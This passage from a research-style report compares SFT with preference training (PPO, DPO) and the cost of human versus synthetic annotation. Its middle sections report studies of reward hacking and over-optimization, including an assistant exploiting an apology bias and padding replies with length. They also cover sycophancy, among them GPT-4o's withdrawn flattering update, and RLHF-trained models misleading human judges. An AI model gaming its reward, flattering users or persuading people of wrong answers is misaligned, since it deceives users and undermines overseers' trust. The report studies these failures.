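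Someone who asks a factual question once may not notice the loss of variety. It matters more for brainstorming, or for best-of-$n$ sampling, which gains nothing if all the candidates are alike. Raising the temperature makes sampling more random, but it is not always a good remedy. Rafailov and colleagues found that people preferred the PPO model's summaries at temperature 1 to its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time.

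Preference training can also damage abilities it isn't meant to change. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests. To counter this, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the PPO stage, which made little difference to how much contractors liked the replies.

Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that online training does less of this damage than offline training. On programming tests, which have checkable answers, Tülu 2 scored 45.1 after SFT. Averaged over the five datasets on which they tried both methods, its score fell to 43.5 after DPO and rose to 46.4 after PPO. Training on volunteers' choices from Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO. The researchers infer that the Arena's volunteers generally preferred more toxic replies, so PPO may have lowered safety less only because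 it learned that preference less thoroughly.

SFT can have similar side effects, and keeping the model close to its starting point can help with those too. In medical tests with definite answers, Zhu, Su and colleagues found that a KL penalty more than reversed the damage from a modified form of SFT.

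## What goes wrong with each method?

A reward model only approximates what people want, so it gives some replies higher scores than they deserve. PPO trains the assistant to write whatever scores highly, including those replies. If developers continue this training far enough, the score keeps rising while the replies get worse, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking. Top-reply SFT avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reward model, but it trains the assistant to reproduce whatever volunteers wrote, including their mistakes.

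### The score rises while quality falls

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label the better reply in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. As they optimized assistants against the proxies, the proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell.

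Two simple formulas fit the gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized assistant and the SFT model it started from. The gain in gold score is then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how much early optimization helps, and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

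The curve is flat near its peak, so a best-of-$n$ user who overshoots the ideal distance by 20% loses only 4% of the gain. But the user can't tell from the proxy score when the peak has passed.

Random error in the proxy explains part of this. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of a reply's true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A reply that scores 2 points above the mean is then, on average, only 1 point better than the mean, because noise accounts for half of its apparent advantage. In this model, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall in true quality requires another cause or a different kind of noise. One possibility is that the proxy is much less reliable on the unusual replies that strong optimization produces.

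*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model with an easily seen flaw. It had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, and the assistant exploited this so persistently that training collapsed.

### More comparisons help, but slowly

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models, whatever their size, predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more data and larger proxies both improved the gold score. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not.

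They could not find a clean law for the effect of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The argument treats training as picking the best of many random draws. The expected maximum of $N$ draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of $\log N$, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by 12%. The formula also implies that developers with little data should stay close to the SFT model, because once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from that model adds risk without benefit.

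Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain there. A straight line explained only 57%, so the diminishing returns are much better supported than the formula. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. However, they tested best-of-$n$ and a calculated approximation to reinforcement learning rather than training any assistants, and no people judged the replies. All their comparisons also included text from the model they were optimizing, unlike Open Assistant's.

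### Penalties and groups of reward models

The Open Assistant team relied on a KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't change the gold score at a given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

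In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried using five reward models together, all trained on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. Their scores should be similar for replies like those in the comparisons, and are more likely to differ where the comparisons offer little guidance.

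Suppose five reward models give a rambling reply scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give a plain reply 1.5. The rambling reply has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, but the plain reply has the higher minimum, 1.5 against 1. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The rambling reply's variance is 4, so with a multiple of 0.5 its score falls to 0, while the plain reply has no variance and stays at 1.5.

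To imitate disagreement among annotators, Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the pairs. With these labels, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimization under best-of-$n$ sampling, but the two cautious rules prevented it. An ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model, compared with 30% when the labels were clean. Under PPO, the cautious rules prevented over-optimization only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the assistant's final quality.

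*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less compute because it uses one reward model with three output layers instead of three complete models. This ensemble also reduced over-optimization under PPO.

An ensemble can't correct a bias that all its members share. If volunteers tended to rank long replies first, five reward models trained on their rankings will probably all score long replies highly, leaving no disagreement to penalize. Choosing the most accurate reward model doesn't reliably prevent over-optimization either. In one of Coste and colleagues' tests, over-optimization occurred with some of the more accurate models but not with the one that was worst at predicting held-out comparisons.

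Coste and colleagues' work has little connection to Open Assistant. They used the project's prompt format, and their published code, *llm_optimization*, builds on its training library. But their assistants and proxy reward models were Pythia models, and their instructions and gold reward model came from AlpacaFarm. They did not use the volunteers' rankings or the assistants that Open Assistant had trained.

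### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but it over-optimizes too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's replies to those in the dataset, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. DPO's implicit scores evidently have errors that training can exploit, just as a reward model's scores do. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that aggressive optimization against an imperfect measure harms true quality in both families of methods.

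Developers now often replace a learned preference score with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score used for training and a separate gold score rose together for about 240 steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and had fallen by step 600, while the training score went on to 72%. The problem therefore comes from optimizing hard against an imperfect measure, whether or not that measure is based on human rankings.

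### Longer replies

Coste and colleagues give a few examples of what an over-optimized assistant writes. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the assistant trained with PPO against a single reward model named an airport, then repeated for more than a hundred words that it was a major hub and a popular destination. The researchers infer that the reward model had come to give long answers higher scores regardless of content.

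Length can also make a real improvement look larger than it is. In the Reddit summarization project, about a third of PPO's lead over SFT came from longer summaries. That figure comes from one task with short outputs, so it may not apply to general assistants.

Adjusting a comparison for length changes only the evaluation, but developers can also penalize longer replies during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model but did not cure over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Presumably the assistant learned to exploit other flaws once longer replies no longer raised its score. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to the reference, relied more on length, perhaps because it is a simple feature to learn.

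Penalizing length can also lower the scores of good answers. A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes a necessary warning or a step that a shorter one leaves out, but a fixed penalty per word treats these additions the same as padding.

### Do rankings reward agreement?

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

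To test whether preference data encourages this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user, and estimated how each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, although people also preferred truthful replies, all else equal.

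Because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, classified the users' claims as well as the replies. For each of three datasets, they calculated how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable.

| Gap in percentage points | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
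|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement is strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture different values, slightly penalized it. These results count against the idea that people generally prefer flattery. But if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may still learn the crude rule that agreement is good and apply it to users who are wrong.

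Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias towards sycophancy is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. Chatbot Arena works this way. Open Assistant gave out writing and ranking as separate tasks, so the ranker usually hadn't written the prompt, and its guidelines put accuracy first. If the conjecture is right, Open Assistant's rankings should favour sycophantic replies less than the Arena's votes do.

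### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues also work out how optimization affects such a bias. They start from the formula for the ideal assistant, in which a weaker KL penalty $\beta$ gives the scores more influence. Suppose an SFT model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.5 higher than every correction. The ideal assistant then agrees 41% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. If the corrections had scored 0.5 higher instead, agreement would have fallen to 21% with $\beta = 1$ and almost to zero with $\beta = 0.1$.

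The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models usually gave the corrections a higher average score, but they scored the agreeing replies higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

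To remedy this, they propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, subtracting 0.5 would keep agreement at its original 30%. They prove that the right deduction prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the assistant as little as possible. Detecting agreement reliably is hard, however, because a reply can endorse a belief through emphasis or omission, and the assistant may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

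### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

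Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No test specifically measured sycophancy. But the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of these positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The trial users' approval was weak reassurance because it came from much the same kind of feedback as the new reward.

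This is the clearest public example of human approval making a major product worse, but it is weaker evidence about rankings like Open Assistant's. A thumbs-up is a user's verdict on a single reply, often to a question about their own life, whereas Open Assistant's rankers compared several replies and had written instructions. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no measurement of each change's effect.

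### Wrong answers that sound right

People can reward accuracy only when they can recognize it. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed a user's mistake over a correct one. Wen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary RLHF teaches models to persuade people of wrong answers.

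"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People with only a few minutes per item then judged whether the answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

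A group that set out to build on this work found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model wasn't given any of the story and could score an argument only on how good it sounded. Even before RLHF, the model chose answer B 88.5% of the time. When the group reran one version of the experiment with a newer model, the full stories and written-out reasoning, accuracy rose along with the reward.

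Wen and colleagues replied that such truncation is common in popular training libraries, and named trlx, which Open Assistant used. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who have no time to check a long source. They still say the deception was unintended.

Rewarding a judge's approval rewards persuasion when the judge can't check the answer, and real annotators often can't. But a model that has not seen the story has no honest way to improve, and that situation is unusual. The critics, for their part, reran only one of the settings, without human judges. When they put the truncation back into their new version, accuracy was much lower but still did not decline as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result. The experiment shows how RLHF could produce persuasive errors but gives little idea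 of how often it does.

### The errors that imitation copies

SFT rewards a model equally for reproducing true and false sentences. Rankings can remove some errors before training starts. Suppose one reply in ten contains a false statement and each prompt has two replies. If rankers always prefer a correct reply to a false one, 1% of the top replies will contain an error. If they do so three-quarters of the time, 5.5% will, and if they never notice the errors, the share stays at 10%.

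The errors left in the top-ranked replies are mostly those that rankers failed to spot. Preference training on the same rankings is unlikely to fix them, because the reward model is trained to score those replies higher. Preference training can still help with errors that rankers caught, since it uses the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid.

Confident guessing is harder to filter out because even a true reply can teach it to the model. A volunteer might look up an obscure date and state it plainly. If the model never learned that date in pretraining, copying the reply may teach it to state precise facts whether or not it has learned them.

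In Coste and colleagues' airport example, the model gave precise but unreliable figures after imitation, and optimizing for preferences did not fix this. They had trained a small model by SFT on demonstrations written by an OpenAI model, then used ensembles of reward models to choose from 12,500 of its replies. The replies chosen under the three rules for combining scores put the Seattle airport 10.7, 17.6 and 23.7 miles away. At most one of these can be right, and none of the replies was hedged. After PPO with the two cautious rules, the distances were 43 and about 70 miles.

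Open Assistant's rankings could in principle discourage guessing, because the guidelines placed an admission of ignorance between a correct answer and a wrong one. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.5 and a wrong answer scores 0, an assistant gains from guessing only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Top-reply SFT doesn't create this incentive, because it trains on the correct answer whenever somebody supplied one.

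However, this works only if the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, it will tend to score a confident reply by how often confident replies won. If volunteers' confident replies were right 80% of the time, such a reply might score about 0.8, and the assistant would earn the most reward by always answering confidently, even when it was likely to be wrong. Preference training can still help overall. DPO made Ivison and colleagues' model more truthful, though the model's factual knowledge hardly changed, so it may simply have become more careful about what it asserted.

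### Pasted text and the volunteers' ceiling

Some volunteers pasted in ChatGPT's answers. A model trained to imitate them also learns ChatGPT's style, its errors and the habits it acquired from preference training, so imitation can pass on the faults of RLHF even if the new model never undergoes RLHF. Kilcher and colleagues don't estimate how many of these answers got into the dataset.

Selecting the top reply could increase the share of pasted text in the training data. Suppose 5% of all replies are pasted, each prompt has two replies, and a pasted reply beats a human one 80% of the time because it is longer and more polished. Pasted text would make up almost 8% of the top replies. A reward model trained on the same rankings would also learn to favour that polish, so preference training would strengthen the effect. Still, users told the project that its models sounded less robotic than commercial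 ones, which suggests that pasted text did not dominate the data.

Even honest, accurate demonstrations limit what imitation can achieve. In the Reddit project, the SFT model only roughly matched the summaries it had imitated, while the PPO model did much better. People could recognize summaries better than those Reddit users had written, and preference training used that ability.

### The same fault before and after preference training

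Shapira and colleagues tested for sycophancy by comparing an SFT model with a version that had also been trained with PPO, and the PPO version gave in to users' mistakes more often. In a more controlled test, they kept the underlying model the same and used best-of-$n$ sampling. Choosing from more samples made the answers more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest.

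Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results when they optimized replies against the reward model behind Claude 2: some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then made a second version of the reward model by showing it a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Best-of-$n$ sampling with this version produced more truthful replies. The damage therefore depends heavily on what the reward model favours, which developers can influence without giving up preference training.

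They can also reduce the damage by improving the demonstrations. In the earlier example, a score advantage of 0.5 for agreement raised an SFT model's rate of agreeing with a false belief from 30% to 41%. If better demonstrations had first lowered the rate to 2%, the same reward model and penalty would have raised it only to about 3%.

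## When is it worth paying people to rank replies rather than write them?

Most teams have to choose between paying people to write replies and paying them to rank replies, though Open Assistant avoided this choice because its volunteers worked for free. Teams can now also use a language model to write a reply or compare two for roughly a cent.

### What a reply and a ranking cost

Published prices for human judgements range from about 10 to 70 cents. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour, or about 30 cents a comparison. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), workers earned $18 an hour, and $1,000 bought 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single replies, or 17 cents per judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives 10 to 70 cents per pair. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a commercial annotation service's price of 67 cents.

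At those wages, 30 cents pays for about 50 seconds of work and 17 cents for about half a minute. Either is enough time to read two short replies but not to check their facts.

The usual estimate for the cost of a written example is 50 cents to a dollar, excluding the cost of designing the task. Both *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) and Raghavendra and colleagues take this estimate from a 2021 paper about language benchmarks. It looks too low for an assistant's reply, because a dollar pays for less than three minutes of work at $21 an hour, and Open Assistant's volunteers often had to look things up before answering. A reply that takes fifteen minutes would cost about $5, as much as 17 comparisons.

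Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data company costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. Teams often throw out much of the early data while they and the annotators settle the instructions. Rankings also go out of date faster than good written replies, which can still be used on the next model. A team wants rankings of its current model's replies, so it needs its training code and tests ready when the batches arrive, and it may have to buy new rankings when the model changes.

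### How many people should judge each pair?

If three-quarters of all potential annotators would prefer the better of two replies, one vote picks it 75% of the time, a majority of three 84% and a majority of five 90%. If only 60% would prefer it, a team needs about 40 votes to reach 90%. Extra votes therefore buy more accuracy on fairly clear pairs than on close ones.

The best way to use a fixed number of votes also depends on the training method. Suppose voters split 75-25 on every pair. Labeling 300 pairs once each takes 300 votes and gives 225 right labels and 75 wrong ones. Labeling 100 pairs three times each and taking the majority uses the same number of votes and gives about 84 right and 16 wrong. A reward model learns from all the pairs together, so wrong labels partly cancel right ones, and right labels outnumber wrong ones by 150 under the first plan and about 68 under the second.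 For top-reply SFT, the quality of the training replies depends on the error rate, which is 25% under the first plan and about 16% under the second.

NVIDIA's experience suggests that agreement between annotators can matter for reward models too. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) describes a 2024 dataset of 10,681 prompts with two replies each. NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of the replies, another open model 8% and people 6%. At least three annotators rated each reply, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. The team had used one annotator per reply for its previous dataset, HelpSteer, but switched because early tests showed that agreement was crucial for training.

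The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded about half of all annotations, so each usable rating cost roughly as much as two collected ones. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Clearer guidelines and quality checks contributed, but some of the rise is automatic, because removing ratings that disagree raises agreement even if the remaining ones are no more accurate. The original public release contained only merged ratings.

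Wang and colleagues also tested Open Assistant's data. They trained Llama 3 70B as a reward model on each of four human datasets and measured how often it gave the better of two replies the higher score on the RewardBench benchmark.

| Training data | Overall | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% |
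| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% |

The volunteers' data did better overall than Anthropic's paid comparisons. It matched HelpSteer2 on ordinary chat but fell far behind on the hard pairs, where the task is closer to telling a good reply from an excellent one. Careful and careless volunteers' replies differ a lot, so a reward model trained on rankings of them may learn little about small differences. HelpSteer2 has one unfair advantage, because its team combined five kinds of rating using weights apparently tuned on the benchmark. For a larger model, though, using the helpfulness rating alone lowered the score by only one point.

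In Chatbot Arena's data, each pair has only one vote, so there is nothing to merge and no way to measure disagreement about it.

### What $10,000 buys

The table compares three plans for spending $10,000, first with quickly written replies at $1 each and then with careful ones at $5. Each pair of replies gets three votes, at 30 cents a vote. The calculation leaves out the cost of replies from a model because it is so small.

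| Plan | Written replies at $1 | Written replies at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| One written reply per prompt, no rankings | 10,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
| Two written replies per prompt, ranked | 3,450 prompts | 920 prompts |
| 1,000 written replies, then rankings of the model's own replies | 10,000 ranked pairs | 5,600 ranked pairs |

The second plan, Open Assistant's, would be the hardest for a paying team to justify. The votes add only 90 cents per prompt, but the team also pays for a losing reply that top-reply SFT throws away, so it gets less than half as many prompts as under the first plan. The plan made more sense for Open Assistant, which had free labour and needed the rankings for quality control anyway.

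The third plan is close to what Raghavendra and colleagues recommend. In more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, they tested different ways of dividing a fixed number of examples between SFT and DPO. Below about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. Above that, preference data became the better choice. On summarization, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT.

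Dropping SFT entirely was a mistake, especially in mathematics. A pretrained model often answered with just a number or phrase, and DPO alone did not reliably teach it to show its working in the required format. Moving less than a tenth of the examples to SFT fixed most of this problem and raised scores by 15% to 20%.

The researchers counted examples rather than dollars in these runs, but they also tried a range of relative prices. SFT was the better choice only for small budgets, or when a written reply cost much less than a comparison. Prices of $5 for a careful reply and 30 cents for a vote favor paying for rankings instead.

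One weakness is that the money spent on preferences also bought different text. For summarization, the SFT examples were Reddit users' own summaries, while the comparisons came from OpenAI's later project and included summaries written by its models. So some of the benefit could come from better summaries rather than from the judgements. Rafailov and colleagues' experiment makes this less likely, because they gained little from SFT on the preferred summaries from the same project.

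### Why Meta stopped buying written replies

Meta moved from writing replies to ranking them partway through a project. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team first set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and paid annotators to write a smaller number of better ones, stopping at 27,540. When the researchers compared 180 of the human replies with the SFT model's outputs, the outputs were often just as good. They then put more of the annotation effort into comparisons and eventually collected over 1.4 million.

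If annotators write no better than the model on average, copying their replies can't raise its average quality, but having them compare the model's own replies could. If the quality of those replies follows a normal distribution, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose an annotator picks the better one three times out of four, regardless of how close the two are in quality. The chosen replies then average 0.28 standard deviations above the mean, half of the possible gain, even if the annotator couldn't have written either reply.

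*Llama 2* compares judging replies to art criticism, which doesn't require being able to paint. Even skilled annotators write in very different ways, and SFT learns from their poor replies as well as their good ones. Meta's researchers thought people vary less when they compare replies, which would let a reward model quickly learn to give the worst ones low scores. Many of the researchers preferred written examples at the start of the project, but they came to regard reinforcement learning as highly effective for its cost.

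Meta's report describes its decision to collect about fifty comparisons for every written example but doesn't test that decision. Meta kept changing the data, the reward models and the training method during the project. Spending the same money on much better writers might also have worked.

Ranking also gets harder as the replies improve. Meta's annotators recorded how much better they thought the preferred reply was. The helpfulness reward model matched their choices on 80.7% of the pairs they called significantly different, but on only 54.7% of those they called negligibly different. Interconnects' 2023 blog post *How RLHF actually works* describes an annotator reading two coherent answers of several paragraphs and choosing between them mostly on style, usually without checking the facts.

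Old comparisons also transferred poorly to the new model. One of Open Assistant's published reward models matched the choices of Meta's annotators on 53.8% of helpfulness pairs, barely better than guessing, while Meta's own matched 63.2%. Meta bought new comparisons in weekly batches partly because it expected a reward model to lose accuracy as the assistant's replies changed.

### Who writes and ranks for open models now

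Builders of open models have largely stopped paying people to write ordinary replies. Lambert, first author of the 2024 report on the open training recipe Tülu 3, thinks synthetic data has largely replaced human-written replies for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Strong models now write better replies than most people can produce in large numbers. The exceptions are some of the hardest reasoning problems and unfamiliar professional work, such as tasks in law and healthcare.

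The scale of the training data alone would make it difficult to have people write the replies. In *Lecture 2* of an online course, Lambert gives Tülu 3's approximate budget as a million prompts for SFT, another million for preference training and 10,000 to 100,000 for reinforcement learning. A million human replies would cost at least $500,000 at the low published price. Raghavendra and colleagues paid GPT-4o's price of 0.23 cents per mathematics solution, so a million would cost $2,300. About a year after Tülu 3, Olmo 3's developers used an SFT dataset of about 20 billion tokens, about 67 times the 300 million Lambert gives for Tülu 3 in the same lecture. Much of the growth came from longer replies with written-out reasoning.

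Developers can also make preference pairs without asking anyone to rank replies. In mathematics, they pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For instructions such as "respond in all lowercase", they prompt a model once with the instruction and once without it, and a program confirms which reply complies. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that, in narrow areas like these, such pairs can be better for training than pairs judged on general quality.

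On-policy distillation does away with both written replies and rankings. The model in training, called the student, writes a reply, and a stronger teacher model then gives its own probability for each token. The student's reward for token $t_j$ is

$$A_j = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(t_j \mid t_{<j}) - \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the reward is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. With the probabilities reversed, it is −0.69. The student still imitates, as in SFT, but it trains on its own replies, so it learns what to do after its own mistakes. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models whose developers have used newer forms of distillation.

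It is unclear how much developers still use human rankings. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series comes closest. Many new teams use a language model's judgements or someone else's reward model instead. The leading commercial laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but nobody outside them knows what share of their preference data comes from people.

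### Can a language model replace the rankers?

Dubois and colleagues made one of the cleaner comparisons between human and language model judges, because both judged replies from the same SFT model to the same instructions. Their panel of simulated judges agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single crowdworker. Each simulated judgement cost 1.2 cents, while a human one cost 30 cents.

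The resulting assistants were less evenly matched. In human evaluations, PPO on human choices raised the SFT model's win rate from 44% to 55%, while PPO on GPT-4's choices raised it to 50%. GPT-4's labels therefore gave about half the benefit for a small fraction of the price. The five-point gap is only about twice its standard error. It may also overstate the advantage of human labels, because the evaluators came from the same small group of crowdworkers whose preferences the human-trained assistant had learned.

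Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, asked what a fixed sum would buy today. They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on the preferred replies and then with DPO on the pairs. They priced a human pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair, in which models wrote the replies and chose the winner, at 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. A budget of $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

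Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and with more data one model's helpfulness win rate fell from 88% to 79%. Human data from HelpSteer3, the latest in NVIDIA's series, kept improving the models, and at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three. In summarization, human data never caught up, and Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 59% with it, compared with 72% with synthetic data. Splitting the money between the two kinds generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

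The price used for human data is debatable. It comes from a project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, and Banerjee and colleagues varied it only between $1.00 and $1.60. At Dubois and colleagues' price of 30 cents per pair, the same 10,000 pairs would cost $3,000, which is still about ten times the cost of the synthetic data.

A bigger difficulty is that the human and synthetic datasets contain different replies. A model from the Tülu 3 project wrote the synthetic ones. The human summarization pairs date from OpenAI's 2020 project, so SFT on the preferred replies alone could have given the synthetic data a lead. The helpfulness comparison is fairer because HelpSteer3 consists of assistants' replies, and human data eventually won there. The study is a better guide to which dataset to buy than to whether people or models judge better. A language model also determined the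 win rates. In a sample of 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers on 72% and 76%, and they agreed with each other on 80%.

In the study, writing all the synthetic helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67, almost 99% of the combined total. With human workers, by contrast, a comparison usually costs less than a careful reply. The judging was expensive mainly because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. One vote per pair would have cost about $33, still about twice as much as the writing.

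### Sending people only the hard pairs

A team can also let a language model label everything and have people correct it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to find the likely mistakes:

1. A language model picks a winner in every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels and subtracts the loser's score from the winner's in each pair.
3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, so the team keeps it. If the gap is strongly negative, the team reverses the label without asking anyone.
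4. People label pairs from the doubtful region next to the reversed ones. The team then trains a new reward model on the improved labels and repeats the process.

On Anthropic's comparisons and the Reddit summaries, this method came close to the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. At Dubois and colleagues' prices, labelling 10,000 pairs this way would cost about $330 ($120 for the model's labels and $210 for 700 human ones), compared with $3,000 for full human labelling with one vote per pair. Assistants trained with DPO on the corrected labels did better than those trained on the original human labels, perhaps because the process also removed some human mistakes.

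The method finds labels that don't fit the pattern, so it should work best on scattered errors. If the language model consistently preferred longer replies, the reward model would learn that preference as the pattern, and the biased labels would look correct. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the confident labels, fewer than 0.1% of all pairs, which could reveal a large mismatch but probably not a moderate bias. It would be sensible to have people judge a larger random sample as well.

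*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process built on those pairs selected tens of millions more. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to the initial set brought almost no improvement. The paper credits the human work with most of the improvement but also says the largest gains came in the automatic stage. Both could be true if the automatic selection depended heavily on the verified pairs.

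### What people still add

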